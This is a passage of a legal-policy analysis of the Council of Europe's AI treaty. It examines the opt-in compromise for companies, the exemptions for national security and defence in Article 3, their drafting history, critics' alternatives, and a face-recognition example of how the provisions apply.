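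The United States also probably did not need the opt-in model for legal reasons. Under an opt-out treaty, it could have exempted its companies and kept full obligations for its public authorities. Critics wrote to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country "to sacrifice safeguards". Hoxtell suggests that the motive was political, since the final wording spared Washington the inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. American negotiators may have been right that they could not sign an opt-out text, but they also had good reason to say so as a bargaining tactic.

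The compromise makes little difference to people in the EU, because the AI Act applies to companies there anyway. It matters more in countries that ratify the treaty without a comparable law and choose "other appropriate measures". An opt-out treaty would have required their governments either to apply its safeguards to companies or to declare publicly that they would not.

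## The exemptions for national security and defence

The third dispute was about AI that states use for their own protection, such as military systems and intelligence agencies' surveillance tools. Article 3 of the Convention deals with national security and national defence in separate paragraphs that have different effects, though people often conflate the two.

### What Article 3(2) and Article 3(4) do

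Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe treaty, a Party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may choose to do so. The exemption comes with the "understanding" that such activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions and processes.

Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the Convention. Unlike the national security exemption in Article 3(2), it does not include an understanding that exempt activities will comply with international law, and it does not let governments choose whether to apply the Convention. A government can hold its army to the same standards under domestic law, but the Convention does not require it to. The Convention defines neither national security nor national defence.

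The security exemption also covers private contractors. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, it applies "regardless of the type of entities" that carry out the activity. A company that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence agency therefore benefits from the exemption as the agency does. The exemption is limited to the security purpose, so if the system also has other uses, the Convention still covers those. The Convention also covers regular police work, including work against threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake.

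The drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's founding treaty, but that article does not clearly justify the exclusion. Babická and Giacomin argue that it keeps the organisation out of matters such as military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations, while other articles give it authority over human rights. They also point to Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets states suspend some of their obligations in wartime and would serve no purpose if human rights law did not apply to defence. The Council of Europe could probably have covered the effects of military AI on human rights without regulating military policy.

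### How the wording changed

The negotiations started from a text that covered national security, and the exemption came late.

| Text | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | Covered | Excluded |
| Working draft, July 2023 | Covered, with limited exceptions | Covered, with limited exceptions |
| December 2023 draft | Four options | Proposed exclusion |
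| Final text, March 2024 | Each Party may leave it out | Excluded |

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) excluded only AI used for national defence. States could restrict people's access to redress and to safeguards such as human review, but only by law and where "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society".

The Council of Europe's July draft did not exclude national security or defence from the treaty. It allowed exceptions to the treaty's principles for security, defence and several other purposes, as long as a Party's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. The committee had not yet discussed this wording.

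By December, delegations were choosing among four options in the Council of Europe's next draft. Options A and A2 exempted activities that protect "essential" national security interests. Option C allowed a Party to restrict the treaty's provisions where necessary to protect such interests. All three applied only if the activities complied with international human rights law. Option B preserved each Party's ability to take the security measures "it determines are necessary", consistent with its international obligations.

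The final text is closest to option A, but looser. Negotiators deleted "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". They also extended the exemption to any activity "related to" the protection of security interests.

Hoxtell counts the understanding as a victory for civil society, citing an interview with a civil society representative. The victory looks smaller when compared with the December draft, in which all four options already mentioned human rights law and three made compliance a condition. The observers may have helped to add or keep this language, but the wording they ended up with was weaker than most of the options from three months earlier.

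### Who wanted national security left out

The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security but not companies, according to Hoxtell. American officials reportedly argued that a future global standard should not let rights-respecting states make exceptions for security. They also expected that covering security would keep governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, from joining unless those governments accepted the obligations. The United States eventually gave way because the EU and other states could not change their position.

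The evidence for this account is thin. Only two of Hoxtell's seven interviews, those with an unnamed government participant and the civil society representative, support the description of the American position. The argument about China comes from the civil society representative alone. The December draft cannot confirm the account because it does not attribute its options to delegations.

Press coverage gives a different impression of the United States, which Euractiv described in June 2023 as pushing to water down the treaty. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can want a treaty that is narrow on companies and broad on state security. In February 2024, ANSA's *AI, CoE calls for ban on practices that undermine democracy* (2024) still listed the security exemption among the unresolved issues. That fits Hoxtell's description of a major sticking point, but it does not show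 which side the United States took.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exclude national security. EU governments insisted on adding that exclusion, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each country. The final Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes. A Commission representative told Hoxtell that the governments also gave the Commission no mandate to include security in the Council of Europe treaty. Babická and Giacomin write that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion in the treaty to match the Act.

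EU documents support the claim about the mandate, but they indicate that the governments bore more responsibility than the interview suggests. In October 2022 the Council of the European Union considered two versions of the mandate. Option A kept national security within the treaty's scope, while stating that it remained each country's responsibility. Option B required the EU to seek its removal, "contrary to what is provided for in the zero draft", so that the treaty would match the AI Act.

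The decision that the Council of the European Union adopted in November is closer to option A. It states that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and it provides for negotiations that fall partly within national powers. The detailed negotiating directives are in a separate addendum, which may have been stricter. The decision itself authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, so the Commission could not have offered to cover security. But every EU government had its own seat and vote in the CAI and could have argued for covering security, subject to its duty to support the EU's negotiator.

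The exclusion also made it easier for the EU to join the treaty without its member states. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission argued that the whole convention might fall within exclusive EU competence. This claim was hard to reconcile with a zero draft that covered national security. Excluding national security made it much more plausible, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) accepted that only the Union should become a Party. This does not prove that the Commission sought the exclusion for that reason.

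### Exemption or case-by-case restriction

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO) offered the most developed alternative. Its 2023 paper, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, argued that human rights treaties already accommodate national security without exempting it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict certain rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, to protect national security, but the restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. National authorities have some latitude in judging whether a restriction meets these conditions, known as the margin of appreciation, but no blanket exception.

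CINGO therefore proposed that the treaty either leave out national security, so that national courts would weigh it against rights under existing law, or mention it only as a ground for restrictions that meet the usual test.

The difference between an exemption and case-by-case restrictions matters most for duties that do not threaten secrecy. An intelligence agency may have good reason not to tell a suspect that an AI system has flagged him. Under case-by-case restrictions, it could withhold that information but would still have to assess the system's risks, document its use and accept independent oversight, unless it could justify limiting those duties too. Under an exemption, the treaty requires none of this for activities related to national security.

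CINGO's proposal was also practical, since the drafts of January and July 2023 had used similar techniques. Neither draft would have required governments to publish intelligence secrets. The proposal's main burden on governments would have been having to justify each restriction.

Other critics made similar objections. ECNL's joint statement of July 2023 opposed blanket exemptions for security and defence, and AlgorithmWatch's appeal of January 2024 warned that a security exemption could become a cover for abuses. The Parliamentary Assembly's unsuccessful amendments included a limit on the exemption, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. ANSA's *Council of Europe adopts first AI treaty* (2024) reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also asked for the exemption to be reconsidered.

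One of governments' two main arguments for the exemptions was sovereignty. EU countries in particular insisted that security was a national responsibility. This is a good reason for the Commission not to negotiate on security, but a weaker one for states to exclude it from a treaty they were negotiating themselves. All 46 members of the Council of Europe already accept that the European Court of Human Rights can review their security measures.

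They also answered, in the Explanatory Report, that existing human rights law still applies to exempt activities. This is correct, so the exemption does not legalise anything. But the Explanatory Report also describes the whole Convention as a way to make existing human rights obligations effective when states use AI. If those obligations were enough on their own for intelligence agencies, they would also be enough for welfare offices, and the treaty would have little purpose.

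The answer is even weaker outside Europe. CINGO pointed out that the European Convention does not bind the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Mexico. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, also requires restrictions to be lawful and necessary, but it has no court that can issue binding judgments.

### Does the "understanding" add a duty?

The understanding in Article 3(2) could be a condition, so that a Party loses the exemption for any activity that violates human rights law, or it could only record what the Parties expect of one another.

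The Explanatory Report offers some support for the stricter reading, because it says that exempt activities "must" comply with international law and repeats the test of legality, necessity and proportionality. But the report also says that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The drafting history supports the weaker reading, because negotiators considered a clear condition and chose softer words.

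Even on the stricter reading, the understanding would add little. It refers to "applicable" international law, meaning obligations the state already has. The reference to democratic institutions looks more original, but the Explanatory Report ties it to each country's own legislation.

Enforcement is weaker still. The treaty has no court, so the Conference of the Parties would be the main place to question how a government uses the exemption. The EU would be the largest bloc in the Conference if it obtains the 27 votes it wants, but under its 2025 decision, the Commission must refrain from "discussing or taking any position on" AI activities related to national security at Conference meetings.

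The understanding is therefore best read as a safeguard against misuse of the treaty. A government cannot plausibly cite Article 3(2) as permission to violate human rights, and a national court could use the wording to reject such an argument. But a person whom an intelligence agency has wrongly identified gains no new way to complain.

### One face-recognition system, three users

To illustrate how the provisions work, suppose a European country has ratified the Convention and uses software that compares faces on live video with a list of wanted people.

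| Use | AI Convention | European Convention on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Police look for suspected thieves | Applies in full | Interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate |
| An intelligence service scans a protest | The state need not apply it if the activity relates to national security | The same test applies to privacy, expression and assembly |
| The army checks people near a base | Does not apply to defence matters | Applies, subject to any valid wartime derogation |

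The police are doing regular law enforcement, so the state must have measures to ensure oversight, accountability and protection against discrimination. If the software wrongly matches members of one ethnic group more often, the state needs a way to identify and reduce that risk. Anyone whose rights the system significantly affects must be able to complain to a competent authority. These duties also apply if a private company runs the cameras for the police.

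If the intelligence service uses the software to look for a foreign agent in the crowd, the state can disregard all of those treaty duties, although the European Convention still requires a legal basis and proportionate use. Babická and Giacomin note that the European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent about how much leeway it gives states in security cases, so the outcome of a complaint would be hard to predict.

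If the service is instead compiling a list of the government's critics, the link to national security is doubtful. Without that link, the AI Convention applies in full, including its duty to protect people's access to public debate. The government is the first to judge whether the link exists, and the treaty provides no independent body to check that judgement. If the service passes its matches to the police for an ordinary vandalism case, the treaty applies to how the police use them.

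The treaty does not cover the army when it protects a base, because this is a matter of national defence. The exclusion depends on the task, however, so it would probably not apply to soldiers who help the police search for looters after a flood. The European Convention on Human Rights still protects the people the army scans. In wartime a state may suspend some of its obligations under the Convention, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

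The same military use would face fewer legal limits in a country outside the Council of Europe. GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI* noted that the treaty would not cover Israel's use of AI in the war in Gaza, although Israel was among the first signatories. The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind Israel either, so the remaining legal limits are the law of armed conflict, UN human rights treaties and Israeli law.
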